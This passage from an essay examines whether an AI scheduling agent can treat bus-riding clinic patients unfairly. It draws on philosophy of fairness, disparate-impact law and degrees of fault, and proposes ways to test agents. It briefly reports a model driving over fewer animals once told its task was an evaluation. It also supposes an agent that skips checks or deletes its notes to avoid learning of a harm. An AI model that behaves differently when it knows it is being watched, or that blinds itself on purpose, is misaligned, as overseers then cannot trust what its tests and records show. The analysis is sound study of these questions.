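These experiments don test whether an agent finds a fact about fairness on its own. In such a test, the fact would be available through the agent's tools, but nobody would mention it and the task would look ordinary. The travel test has this structure, but it concerns animals, and the agent can recognize each harmful option from a single description. An unfair schedule is harder to spot because the agent has to connect facts about many people.

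Researchers could use the clinic as the test. They would give an agent the same patients and slots, instructions to maximise kept appointments, and tools to open patients' notes, look up bus times and make bookings. The riders' notes would mention the bus, but the instructions would not mention transport or fairness. The agent could book riders into late slots without reducing the number of kept appointments, because the best schedules tie on that number.

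The researchers could then check the log of tool calls to see whether the agent had opened the notes and the timetable, and read its report to the manager to see whether it raised the riders' difficulty unasked. They could measure whether it acted by counting the riders with late slots in the final schedule. About 17 would be no better than a lottery. They could also repeat the test with other descriptions of the same job, and with a page of operating instructions added, to find out whether the behaviour lasted. They would wait until the end to ask the agent which patients the schedule had left badly off, because asking earlier would give it a hint.

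They would also need a version in which the bus times don't matter, such as the second town, where late slots don't help riders. An agent that books the riders late in both towns may just have a habit of putting bus users at the end of the day. If it books them late only in the first town, it has probably understood the timetable.

A test scenario would have to look like real work. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that its tractor-driving task was an evaluation, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19% to 10%. The scenario would also need more than one obstacle, because models may notice only the problems that people often write about. A fuller test might include a wheelchair user whose clinic is up a flight of stairs, a problem that probably appears many times in most models' training data, and a patient who can't come on Thursdays because the village's only bus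 doesn't run that day.

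## Whether an act can be unfair without intent

The agent's schedule could be unfair to the bus riders even though nobody at the clinic meant to shut them out and the agent may not be capable of intending anything. Whether it is unfair depends on what makes an act unfair. Philosophers have tried to explain this by what people have a claim to, who ends up worse off, what an act expresses, and how the decision-maker thought about it.

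### Claims and chances

John Broome's paper "Fairness" (1990) separates claims from other reasons for giving somebody a good. A claim rests on a duty to that particular person. A sick patient has a claim to an appointment if the clinic owes her care. If a patient who drives attends more reliably, that is also a reason to book him, but the clinic doesn't owe him an appointment for it. Broome takes fairness to mean satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good such as an appointment can't be divided, a lottery can give people with equal claims equal chances.

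If all 200 patients are equally ill, each should have a one in two chance of a slot. The agent instead gives each driver a two in three chance and each rider none, which is unfair whatever anyone intended. The clinic could avoid this by drawing 100 names at random and giving any riders among them late slots. There are 50 riders and 50 late slots, so the riders would always fit, and the clinic would still expect 90 kept appointments.

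If every slot is early, the lottery results in about ten fewer kept appointments. Broome accepts that other reasons can outweigh fairness. He imagines a mission that will probably kill whoever is sent. One candidate would do the job better than the others but is no more likely to survive. Sending that person may be right, but it is still unfair to them, because being good at the job doesn't weaken their claim to stay alive. The clinic could likewise be right to favour drivers and still treat the riders unfairly.

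Riders should still have some chance of an early slot, even if their claims are weaker because they would benefit less. If claims were proportional to attendance, 0.9 for drivers and 0.5 for riders, each driver should have a 56% chance of a slot and each rider 31%.

### Harm, insult and disregard

Other philosophers ask when discrimination is wrong, which is a narrower question because a schedule can be unfair to someone without discriminating against any group.

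Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), argues that harm is what makes discrimination wrong, and gives extra weight to harm suffered by people who are already badly off. Motives matter only through their effects. This account is hard to apply to the clinic because any full schedule leaves 100 patients without an appointment, and each slot given to a rider is one a driver doesn't get. If the patients are equally ill and equally well off, putting 25 riders in late slots does no less harm in total than booking none. The riders have a stronger complaint if they are poorer or sicker than the drivers, or if the agent does the bookings every month, because then the same 50 people go without each time. Whether the riders count as harmed also depends on what their situation is compared with, since they are worse off than under a lottery but no worse off than if the clinic had never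 opened.

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them, from a position of power, as having lower moral worth. Context and history determine what an act expresses, so people can demean others without intending to. In a country with a history of segregation, seating pupils by race would be demeaning even if the teacher only liked the pattern, while seating them by surname would not be.

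The clinic's schedule probably passes this test, because telling the riders that there are no appointments left isn't an insult. The overbooking software comes closer to failing it, if Black patients sit in a waiting room while others go straight in. But after years of exclusion, the riders seem to have a complaint even if nobody insulted them. Hellman later argued, in a 2018 essay on indirect discrimination, for a separate duty not to compound earlier injustice. That duty could cover the riders if past injustice explains why they have no car, and it resembles Samorani and colleagues' objection to penalising Black patients a second time.

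Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination can be wrong because the decision-maker, in deliberating, fails to give people's interests the weight they deserve, which requires no hostility. A manager who asks for a full schedule without considering who will be left out has given the bus riders' interests no weight. If he had asked about transport and the bus company had wrongly told him that the early buses were running, the schedule would be the same, but he would not have disregarded anyone.

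Eidelson's account therefore explains well how an omission can wrong someone, but it relies heavily on facts about the decision-maker's mind. The clinic's original agent saw only attendance rates, so it could not have weighed a patient's interest in being able to catch the bus. An agent that reads the bus timetable could weigh it, if language models weigh interests at all. DeepSeek V3.1 seemed to discount the animals' interests when it noted that the tractor game set no penalty for hitting them, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision.

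### Whether the agent can be the unfair party

An opposing view is that only a responsible agent can act unfairly, meaning one that can understand the reasons against an act, respond to them and answer for what it did. Friedrich Hayek defended a related position in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), that strictly speaking only human conduct can be just or unjust. In the clinic example, someone who holds the first view would deny that the AI agent treated the riders unfairly, but could still call the schedule an unfair outcome or say that the clinic treated the riders unfairly by relying on it.

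Broome's theory suggests that an act can be unfair without being anyone's fault. A teacher who marks an exam script in good faith, unaware that a page is missing, has marked it unfairly. The example shows that unfairness doesn't require intent, but it doesn't show that an agent without responsibility can act unfairly, because the teacher is still a responsible person who made a mistake. If a scanner had lost the page and marked the script automatically, the pupil would have the same complaint about the mark, but few people would accuse the scanner of unfairness.

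A defender of the harm view could reply that the riders lose their appointments no matter who or what made the list. But a flood can also keep people from a doctor, and a flood doesn't discriminate. Unlike a flood, the agent uses information about people to choose between them, and its choices change when its instructions change. That is a good reason to examine and correct its choices, but it doesn't show that the agent is answerable for them, since simple sorting software does the same.

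Hellman's account is less useful to someone who wants to accuse the agent. A sign reading "no bus passengers" could demean people, but they would blame whoever put it up. Eidelson's account helps only if the agent deliberates in the relevant sense, and whether it does is in dispute.

So the opposing view may well be right about today's agents. It gives the clinic no excuse, however, because the duty to share out care belongs to the clinic, whether it uses a receptionist, a spreadsheet or a language model. The two sides differ most when nobody could reasonably have known about the buses. Broome's theory still makes the schedule unfair, while on the opposing view it may be only unfortunate. At the clinic, one conversation with a rider would have been enough to find out. (Whether failing to have it was reckless or negligent is a separate question.)

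### Liability without intent

Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for over fifty years. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, arises when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

The American doctrine began with a case against a North Carolina power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The Supreme Court's opinion, in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, notes that a lower court had found no intent to discriminate and that the company had made special efforts to help less educated staff. The Court still ruled against the company in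 1971. It held that good intent does not redeem requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minorities and don't measure ability to do the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered an obstacle that, unlike the visible one in Griggs, nobody could explain. The Home Office required staff to pass a test before promotion to certain grades. Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* reports that the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and that the rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. The probability of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why their groups did worse.

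The court held that claimants have to show that the rule caused the disadvantage, which they can do with statistics, but do not have to show why it did. In her judgment, Lady Hale described the law as dealing with "hidden barriers which are not easy to anticipate or to spot".

The court decided a second case at the same time, about a prison chaplain, Mr Naeem. Pay rose with length of service, and the prison service had hired salaried Muslim chaplains only since 2002, so they earned £31,847 on average while Christian chaplains earned £33,811. A lower court had thought the reason for the gap had to be specific to Muslims. Lady Hale disagreed, and said the reason need not be unlawful or within the employer's control. The rule and the background fact produce the disadvantage together, and removing either would end it. In the clinic example, the bus company sets the timetable, but the clinic's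 choice to rank patients by attendance also contributes to the disadvantage.

### The clinic in court

Bus riders are not a protected group, so a claimant would need to rely on a protected characteristic, such as disability. Suppose 40 of the 200 patients are disabled, of whom 25 take the bus and 15 drive. If no bus riders get a slot and two thirds of drivers do, whether or not they are disabled, then 10 of the 40 disabled patients get one (25%), compared with 90 of the other 160 (56%).

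A disabled patient suing in Britain under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 would first identify the disputed rule, the ranking by past attendance, which the clinic applies to everyone. She would then compare its effects on disabled and other patients among all 200 who asked for a slot. The clinic couldn't restrict the comparison to the 100 patients with the best records, because the disputed rule can't be used to choose the comparison group. A fair draw would give disabled patients 20 slots on average, and 10 or fewer in less than one draw in a thousand.

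She must also have suffered the disadvantage herself, and she did, because the ranking left her without a slot. A disabled driver who got no slot would have a weaker case, because he ranked equally with every other driver and missed out by chance.

The clinic can still win by showing that the ranking is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Keeping appointments full is surely legitimate, but patients would keep just as many appointments if the clinic booked riders late, so it would struggle to show that it needs to exclude them. If every slot were early, it could point to ten extra kept appointments. The claimant might then propose telephone consultations or lifts to the clinic. Lady Hale held that a tribunal must consider obvious alternatives and any that someone suggests. Even so, Mr Naeem lost, because the tribunal had accepted the prison service's justification and the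 Supreme Court would not reopen the facts.

What the clinic knew does not affect this claim, but it can affect a claim under section 15 of the same Act, which covers unfavourable treatment arising from a person's disability. The clinic has a defence to a section 15 claim if it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that she was disabled.

American employment law follows similar steps. The claimant identifies a practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative with a smaller disparity would have served the employer as well and that the employer refused to adopt it. An organisation that has compared several versions of its task, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, may already have found such an alternative.

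The most successful fix for the overbooking software could itself lead to a claim of direct discrimination, because it used patients' race to set the schedule.

### The American retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order requires federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and review those already open. It also requires the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Attorney General must also examine whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. In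 December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over unintended effects under Title VII. Lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point to *Mobley v. Workday* as a case in which private claimants are doing so. The change matters more for patients, because private individuals have been unable to sue over unintended racial effects under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). That left enforcement to the agencies that the order now restrains. Black patients who face longer waits at an American clinic would therefore have little federal protection unless they could prove intent.

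### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies, and that he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that it only sells software. Employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday, which could make Workday their agent in the legal sense (a party that acts on another's behalf). A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Liability depends on the function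 the employer delegates, whether a person or a program performs it. The company behind the program bears the liability, which fits the view that an institution is responsible for an agent's unfairness.

Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She held that even if Workday knew about its tools' adverse effects, this was not the same as intending them.

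In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age (HR Dive, 2026). Federal appeals courts in two other regions have ruled that applicants cannot. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed, even for people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state (Insurance Journal, 2026).

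The applicants asked in September 2026 to sue as a class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

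Workday told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a charge of direct discrimination but a poor one to a charge of disparate impact, which a tool can cause without identifying those traits, as the clinic's agent did without knowing who was disabled.

### Who can still sue

European Union law still prohibits indirect discrimination. Under the Race Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must disprove it. The directive that covers disability and age, however, applies only to employment, so a disabled patient shut out of a clinic would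 depend on national law.

| Law | Where it applies | Who can act on unintended effects |
|---|---|---|
| US Title VII and Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment (other titles of the disability act cover services, including clinics) | Workers and applicants; federal agencies have orders to give these cases low priority |
| US Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment | Workers; courts disagree about applicants |
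| US Title VI | Federally funded services | Federal agencies only, where their regulations still allow it |
| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Employment and housing | Individuals and the state's civil rights agency |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Employment and services | Individuals, and in some cases the Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| EU equality directives | Employment; also services for race and sex | Individuals in national courts, with help from national equality bodies |

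A poor bus rider who belongs to no protected group that the ranking disadvantages has no claim under any of these laws. But on Broome's theory, the schedule is as unfair to her as it is to a disabled rider on the same bus.

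## Whether the omission amounts to recklessness

A claim of indirect discrimination can succeed even if nobody was at fault. The riders might still want to know whether somebody was careless, or realised what the schedule would do and used it anyway.

Criminal law has the most precise definitions of fault. Unfair scheduling is rarely a crime, but the same definitions can help distinguish an honest mistake from a more serious fault.

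### Four degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code is a template for state criminal laws, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 2.02 recognises four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable. The table uses the Code's own wording for the first three, as quoted in Ashton's (2021) *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. For negligence, it uses the wording of New Jersey's very similar statute, from LegalFix's *section 2c 2 2*.

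| Mental state | Test for a harmful result | A manager at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's "conscious object" | Dislikes the bus riders and wants to keep them out |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is "practically certain" | Wants a full clinic and knows that the ranking will exclude every rider |
| Recklessness | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Realises that the ranking may well exclude riders and uses it anyway |
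| Negligence | The person "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Never thinks about riders, though a careful manager would have |

A person who acts knowingly thinks the result is more likely than a reckless person does. Both are aware of the risk, unlike a negligent person, whom *The Essence of Culpability* describes as "unreasonably unaware" of it.

Taking a known risk is not always reckless. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's chief drafter, who pointed out that a surgeon can create a substantial risk for a proper purpose. The Code also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave. New Jersey has a similar requirement for criminal negligence and doesn't apply civil standards. A manager who forgot to ask about the buses might therefore be negligent in a civil court, where a lack of reasonable care is usually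 enough, but not in a criminal one.

### Seeing a risk and refusing to look

Under R v Caldwell (1981), English law could treat a person who created an obvious risk of damaging property as reckless even if he had given the risk no thought. The House of Lords overruled that decision in R v G (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had lit newspapers outside a shop and thrown them under a wheelie bin. They left, assuming the papers would burn out, but the fire caused over £1 million of damage, according to E-Law Resources' *R v G & R [2003] 3 WLR House of Lords*. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions. They held that a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur, and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances known to him.

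Their reason was fairness to the defendant. Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* summarises the view that it is neither moral nor just to convict someone, least of all a child, because another person would have seen the danger. Australian federal law also requires awareness of a substantial risk, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*. There is a case for naming the thoughtless offender's fault. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* discusses the proposed term "heedlessness", which means giving no thought to a risk that any reasonable person would find obvious, but objects that this is the same as Caldwell.

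American civil law can be less demanding. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), insurers had used people's credit reports to set prices without sending some of those people the notice federal law required. The US Supreme Court held that civil recklessness generally covers taking an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". Safeco had misread the statute, but its reading was not unreasonable enough to be reckless.

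Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. It required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A person who merely knows of a substantial risk is reckless, which the Court held was not enough for that kind of patent claim.

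### Turning fault into conditions on an algorithm

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent cannot have criminal intent because it has no mind. Ashton assumes instead that intent does not require a human brain, citing crows that bend wire into hooks to reach food. His definitions apply to any system that can choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, and prefer some states of the world to others. He does not claim that such a system should go to prison. One use of the definitions is to help developers build agents that don't intend harm.

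On Ashton's account, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit, or it can be implicit if the agent had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends the implicit version with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and can hardly deny meaning to hurt them. But the same condition implies that a nurse who drives to work instead of walking intends to hit a cyclist, because the nurse knows that driving makes hitting one more likely. Requiring an explicit aim seems better because it keeps purpose separate from recklessness.

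Side effects need a further rule, because an agent could otherwise excuse almost anything as a by-product. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022), Ashton argues that AI researchers use the term loosely, and that calling a harm a side effect implicitly lowers responsibility for it. He proposes drawing a causal graph and marking the outcomes the agent intends, then any intermediate outcomes they require. The agent intends those too, as a cook who wants an omelette intends to break eggs. Anything else the agent's policy causes is a side effect. The agent's culpability depends on whether it caused the harm, whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it, and whether the agent itself foresaw it.

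Whether excluding riders looks intended or like a side effect can depend on how the aim is described. If the clinic has late slots, the agent can reach 90 kept appointments with or without riders, so excluding them is a side effect. If every slot is early, only a schedule without riders has an expected score of 90. Excluding them is then necessary if the aim is the best score, which makes it look intended, but it is not necessary if the aim is a "full clinic".

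The law does not always excuse side effects. Suppose the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they will if the plan works. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it is close to the Code's "knowledge". Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, defines it for an agent that performs an action a in order to bring about y. The agent obliquely intends a side effect x if, by its own estimates, either

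P(x | a) > C or P(x | a, y) > C,

where C is a high level of confidence. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, so the first inequality fails. But they are almost certain to die if the bomb does what the owner wants, so the second one holds. Similarly, an agent might draft a schedule without riders and expect the manager to approve only one draft in five. The riders' exclusion is then unlikely but certain if the agent succeeds.

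This definition fails to account for how much a side effect matters. Ashton observes that it also implies that the bomber obliquely intends to miss a shopping trip.

Neither of the 2021 papers gives a formal definition of recklessness, but one can write the Code's test in similar terms. Let p be the agent's own estimate that its schedule will exclude the riders, and q the estimate that a reasonable agent in its position would make. Let t be the highest probability that is acceptable, given the harm and the reasons for risking it. An agent that goes ahead is reckless if p > t. It is negligent if q > t but p ≤ t. (For criminal fault, the excess would also have to be large.)

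Setting t is difficult, and the value has to come from outside the agent. Ashton notes that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone, so a developer needs to rank harms before the agent can avoid recklessness. Small risks also add up in automated work. If each of 100 independent bookings has a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 39%.

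### A formula for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replace the legal categories with a number between 0 and 1. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, they first calculate

δ = max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′)),

which is how much more likely the outcome is with a than with a′. They then reduce blame if the alternative would have cost more. With c for the cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

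δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across the alternatives.

In the clinic example, let φ be the outcome that riders get fewer than 25 slots. The all-driver schedule makes φ certain and a schedule with 25 riders prevents it, so δ = 1 for anyone who knows the facts. If late slots are available, preventing φ doesn't reduce the number of kept appointments, and blameworthiness is 1. If every slot is early, preventing φ means ten fewer kept appointments, so blameworthiness is (N − 10)/N, which is 0.75 for N = 40 and 0.6 for N = 25.

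These numbers depend on whose probabilities go into the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. He believed the drug was safe, but only because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had. An agent that never learned about the buses would estimate that it made no difference to the riders, so its blameworthiness is 0 by its own probabilities and 1 by those of someone who knew the timetable. The formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, although that choice is most of what separates recklessness from negligence.

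### Four versions of the clinic's agent

Suppose the clinic has late slots and the agent still books only drivers. How serious the fault is depends on what the agent knew and what, if anything, it did in response.

An agent is blameless if nothing in its inputs suggested the exclusion. The original agent had one attendance rate per patient and no way to get more data. A language model may have learned in training that some patients lack transport, but a rate of 0.7 could equally reflect illness, shift work or forgetfulness. To show that the inputs did not suggest the exclusion, the clinic would need a complete record of them. It could also check that they would have been the same in the hypothetical second town, where late slots don't help riders.

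Now suppose that ten of the 200 patients live in a district where everyone takes the bus. The agent's log shows no bookings from there, but the agent never opens it. A fair draw would leave all ten without a slot less than one time in a thousand. This agent is not reckless under R v G because it is unaware of the risk. I would call it negligent if reading the log is a normal part of the job, as it should be for an agent that books the same patients every month. The agent might still be reckless under the civil test in Safeco, but "obvious" seems to describe a warning on the screen better than a pattern in an unopened file. The evidence would be the log, the record of the agent's tool calls, and what careful schedulers do with the same log.

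A third agent writes that the district has probably been missing out, but it doesn't run its tool for comparing requests with bookings by district. If it is only saving a tool call, it is reckless, because it is aware of a substantial risk and could have checked with almost no effort. It is wilfully blind only if it skips the check to avoid finding out. It could have that motive if the clinic had told it to stop and call the manager whenever it knew that a schedule excluded a group, because stopping would lower its score.

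The clinic could test for avoidance by removing the instruction to stop. If the agent then ran the check in 80% of trials, compared with 10% when an unwelcome answer would make it stop, that would be good evidence of avoidance. A rate of 10% in both conditions would suggest neglect instead. Even with evidence of avoidance, a lawyer could argue that skipping a check is not a "deliberate action" of the kind Global-Tech requires, because the company in that case had actively withheld information from its own lawyer.

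The most direct case is an agent that mentions the gap in its reasoning before it books the drivers. If it writes that riders "may be unable to reach" the clinic in time, it is aware of a risk and is reckless to ignore it, because late slots would solve the problem without any downside. If it writes that they will all be left out, it acts knowingly, which is more serious than recklessness. The evidence is the written reasoning, along with proof that the agent wrote it before booking and could have booked differently.

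If every slot were early, the risk that agent takes might be justified, as the surgeon's is, because including riders would mean ten fewer kept appointments. But it would be safer to tell the manager about the conflict before booking anyone, and an agent that does so has not disregarded the risk.

### What could count as awareness

These judgements assume that we can find out what an agent was aware of. Ashton is hopeful about this because a court can examine an algorithm directly, which it can't do with a defendant's mind. But he notes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so there may be no prediction for a court to find.

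People usually look first at a language model's written reasoning. A sentence about the bus is decent evidence that the model had registered the problem, but the sentence may not have influenced the booking. Leaving the bus out is weaker evidence that the model missed the problem, because the model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

An agent's behaviour across variants of a task is harder to fake than its answers to questions. The clinic could run the agent once with a log that shows bookings from every district and once with a log that has a conspicuous blank. If the agent checks the timetable or qualifies its report only when there is a blank, it has presumably noticed the blank. If it behaves the same way both times, there is little reason to think it was aware of the blank, even if it can discuss transport well when asked.

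Researchers can also look inside the model for a representation, a pattern of internal activity that tracks some fact. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied openly available language models that assessed mortgage applications. Paired applications differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or White applicant. The models' approvals were even-handed, but their internal states still encoded race.

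A model can encode a sensitive fact without this being visible in its ordinary decisions, so an internal trace of the fact is poor evidence of recklessness on its own. Representing that a patient takes the bus is different from representing a risk that bus riders will get no appointments, and only the second is awareness in the legal sense. A convincing case would show both that the model represented the risk and that its behaviour changed when the risk changed.

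### Culpable ignorance

Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is the person's own fault. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) gives the example of a doctor who harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, a mistake he would have avoided if he had read a recent medical journal. Smith separates the earlier failure, which she calls the "benighting act", from the later act done in ignorance, and asks whether the doctor is to blame for both or only for not reading the journal.

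An agent can also cause its own ignorance. Suppose that on Monday it shortens its notes to save space and deletes every mention of the buses. On Tuesday it books appointments without knowing about them. An investigator should look at both days, because Tuesday's bookings alone would clear the agent. If the agent had reason to think the deleted notes would matter, it was at fault for deleting them. If the clinic's software had deleted them automatically, whoever configured the software would have caused the ignorance.

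Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), doubts that we can often trace blame back this way. The clinic's manager did not know about the buses because it never occurred to him that there was anything to ask. On Rosen's view, he is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for something earlier that led to it. The same test applies to that earlier failure, so he is to blame only if we can trace his ignorance back to a moment when he knew that he ought to do something and chose not to. Rosen thinks that we can seldom be confident that there was such a moment.

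This is a strong argument against quick moral condemnation, but it matters less for deciding who should fix the schedule. Negligence is judged by what a careful person would have done, and it doesn't require conscious wrongdoing. Rosen's doubts also rest partly on how little we know about other people's minds. An agent's records might sometimes show the moment of conscious wrongdoing that he thinks is so hard to find, if they faithfully reflect how the agent decided.

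Whether an agent was reckless also depends on what kind of thing it didn't know. An agent that never learns about the bus and one that reads about it without seeing the consequence are both unaware of the risk, so either could be negligent but not reckless under R v G. But an agent that worked out that riders would get nothing, and saw nothing wrong with that, would lack only a moral belief.

The Code's definition doesn't excuse that last kind of ignorance, because it requires the person to be aware of the risk but leaves other people to judge whether it was justifiable. Rosen thinks blameless moral ignorance excuses in the same way as blameless ignorance of fact. Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), arguing that someone can be to blame for not caring enough about what matters. Ashton avoids asking whether an algorithm understands the moral significance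 of its actions by relying on the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. That is sensible for a developer, because otherwise the agents that understood least about fairness would have the best excuse.

### Those who framed, built and deployed

The same tests are easier to apply to people. The manager who asked for a full clinic without thinking about transport was probably negligent, since talking to one rider would have revealed the problem. If the receptionist then tells him about the first bus and he leaves the ranking in place, he becomes reckless. If he suspects a gap and has addresses removed from the monthly report so that he won't have to see it, he is wilfully blind. Ashton cites American environmental prosecutions that used wilful blindness against company officers who had protected themselves by delegating. Delegating to an AI agent should not give a manager any more protection.

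The engineer who built the lookup tool is harder to judge. Returning a single attendance rate is harmless if the tool only sends reminders, so her fault depends on what she knew about its use. If she knew that clinics would rank patients by the rate, she should at least have warned them that it averages attendance across different times of day. If a clinic reports the problem and she keeps selling the tool unchanged and without a warning, she is knowingly taking a risk. The manufacturer of the health-programme software faced the same choice once it had confirmed that its scores understated Black patients' needs, and it responded by working on a better target.

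The clinic that deployed the agent had the best chance of finding out, because only it could compare the bookings with the people who had asked for them. Its duty is also ongoing, because a single test in January doesn't help if the bus company changes the timetable in March.

Ashton discusses Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore case about two trading programs in which a central question was when to assess the programmer's state of mind. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price. One trader's program had used a fallback price that its programmer had set nine months earlier. Because the program always did the same thing with the same input, the court looked at his state of mind when he wrote it. The court asked whether he had known that other traders would accept the price only by mistake. Nobody proved that he had, so the trades stood. That approach suits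 a language-model agent less well than a fixed rule, because the agent's builder can't have considered each decision in advance and its operator can keep watching it.

The relevant knowledge may also be split between people. The receptionist knows about the buses, the engineer knows what the tool leaves out, and the manager knows how the clinic scores the agent. Each of them may be unaware of the risk, though together they have all the facts.

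The formula can similarly assign no blame to anyone. Suppose the riders would have got slots only if the engineer had improved the tool and the manager had changed the score. If each was sure that the other would do nothing, both have a blameworthiness of 0, because neither could have changed the outcome alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result disconcerting when many fishermen deplete a shared stock, and suggest first assessing the group as a single agent. The clinic and its supplier could have prevented the exclusion together, so their joint blameworthiness is 1 if both changes cost nothing.

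To divide responsibility, they suggest building on a measure from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). It defines a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would decide the outcome. The engineer's choice would decide the outcome only if the manager's changed, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The measure can't settle the moral question alone because it ignores how burdensome the alternatives would have been, but under it neither person can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

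### Objective standards and the problem of foresight

If fault depends on awareness, a company has a reason to want an agent that notices and records little. Ashton raises a similar worry, that an algorithm could avoid a finding of intent by misjudging how likely a harm is.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs would bear the responsibility. Under this approach, the test would be whether the clinic and its suppliers had taken reasonable care to prevent a gap, regardless of whether the clinic's agent had suspected one.

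The argument in R v G against objective standards is weak here because nobody is proposing to punish the agent. In that case, it was unjust to convict two children for failing to see what an adult would have seen.

It is less clear what "reasonable" should mean for the agent. Ashton discusses a proposal to judge an algorithm against the current state of the art, which would require expert evidence. He also cites a warning that a single standard for people and machines would become very strict for people as machines improved. For the clinic, a fair minimum seems to be what a competent receptionist would know, including when the first bus arrives.

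The main objection is that people can't be careless about what they couldn't foresee. Krook describes a "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for cases where a machine causes harm that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Krook would close part of the gap by making users liable, without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge.

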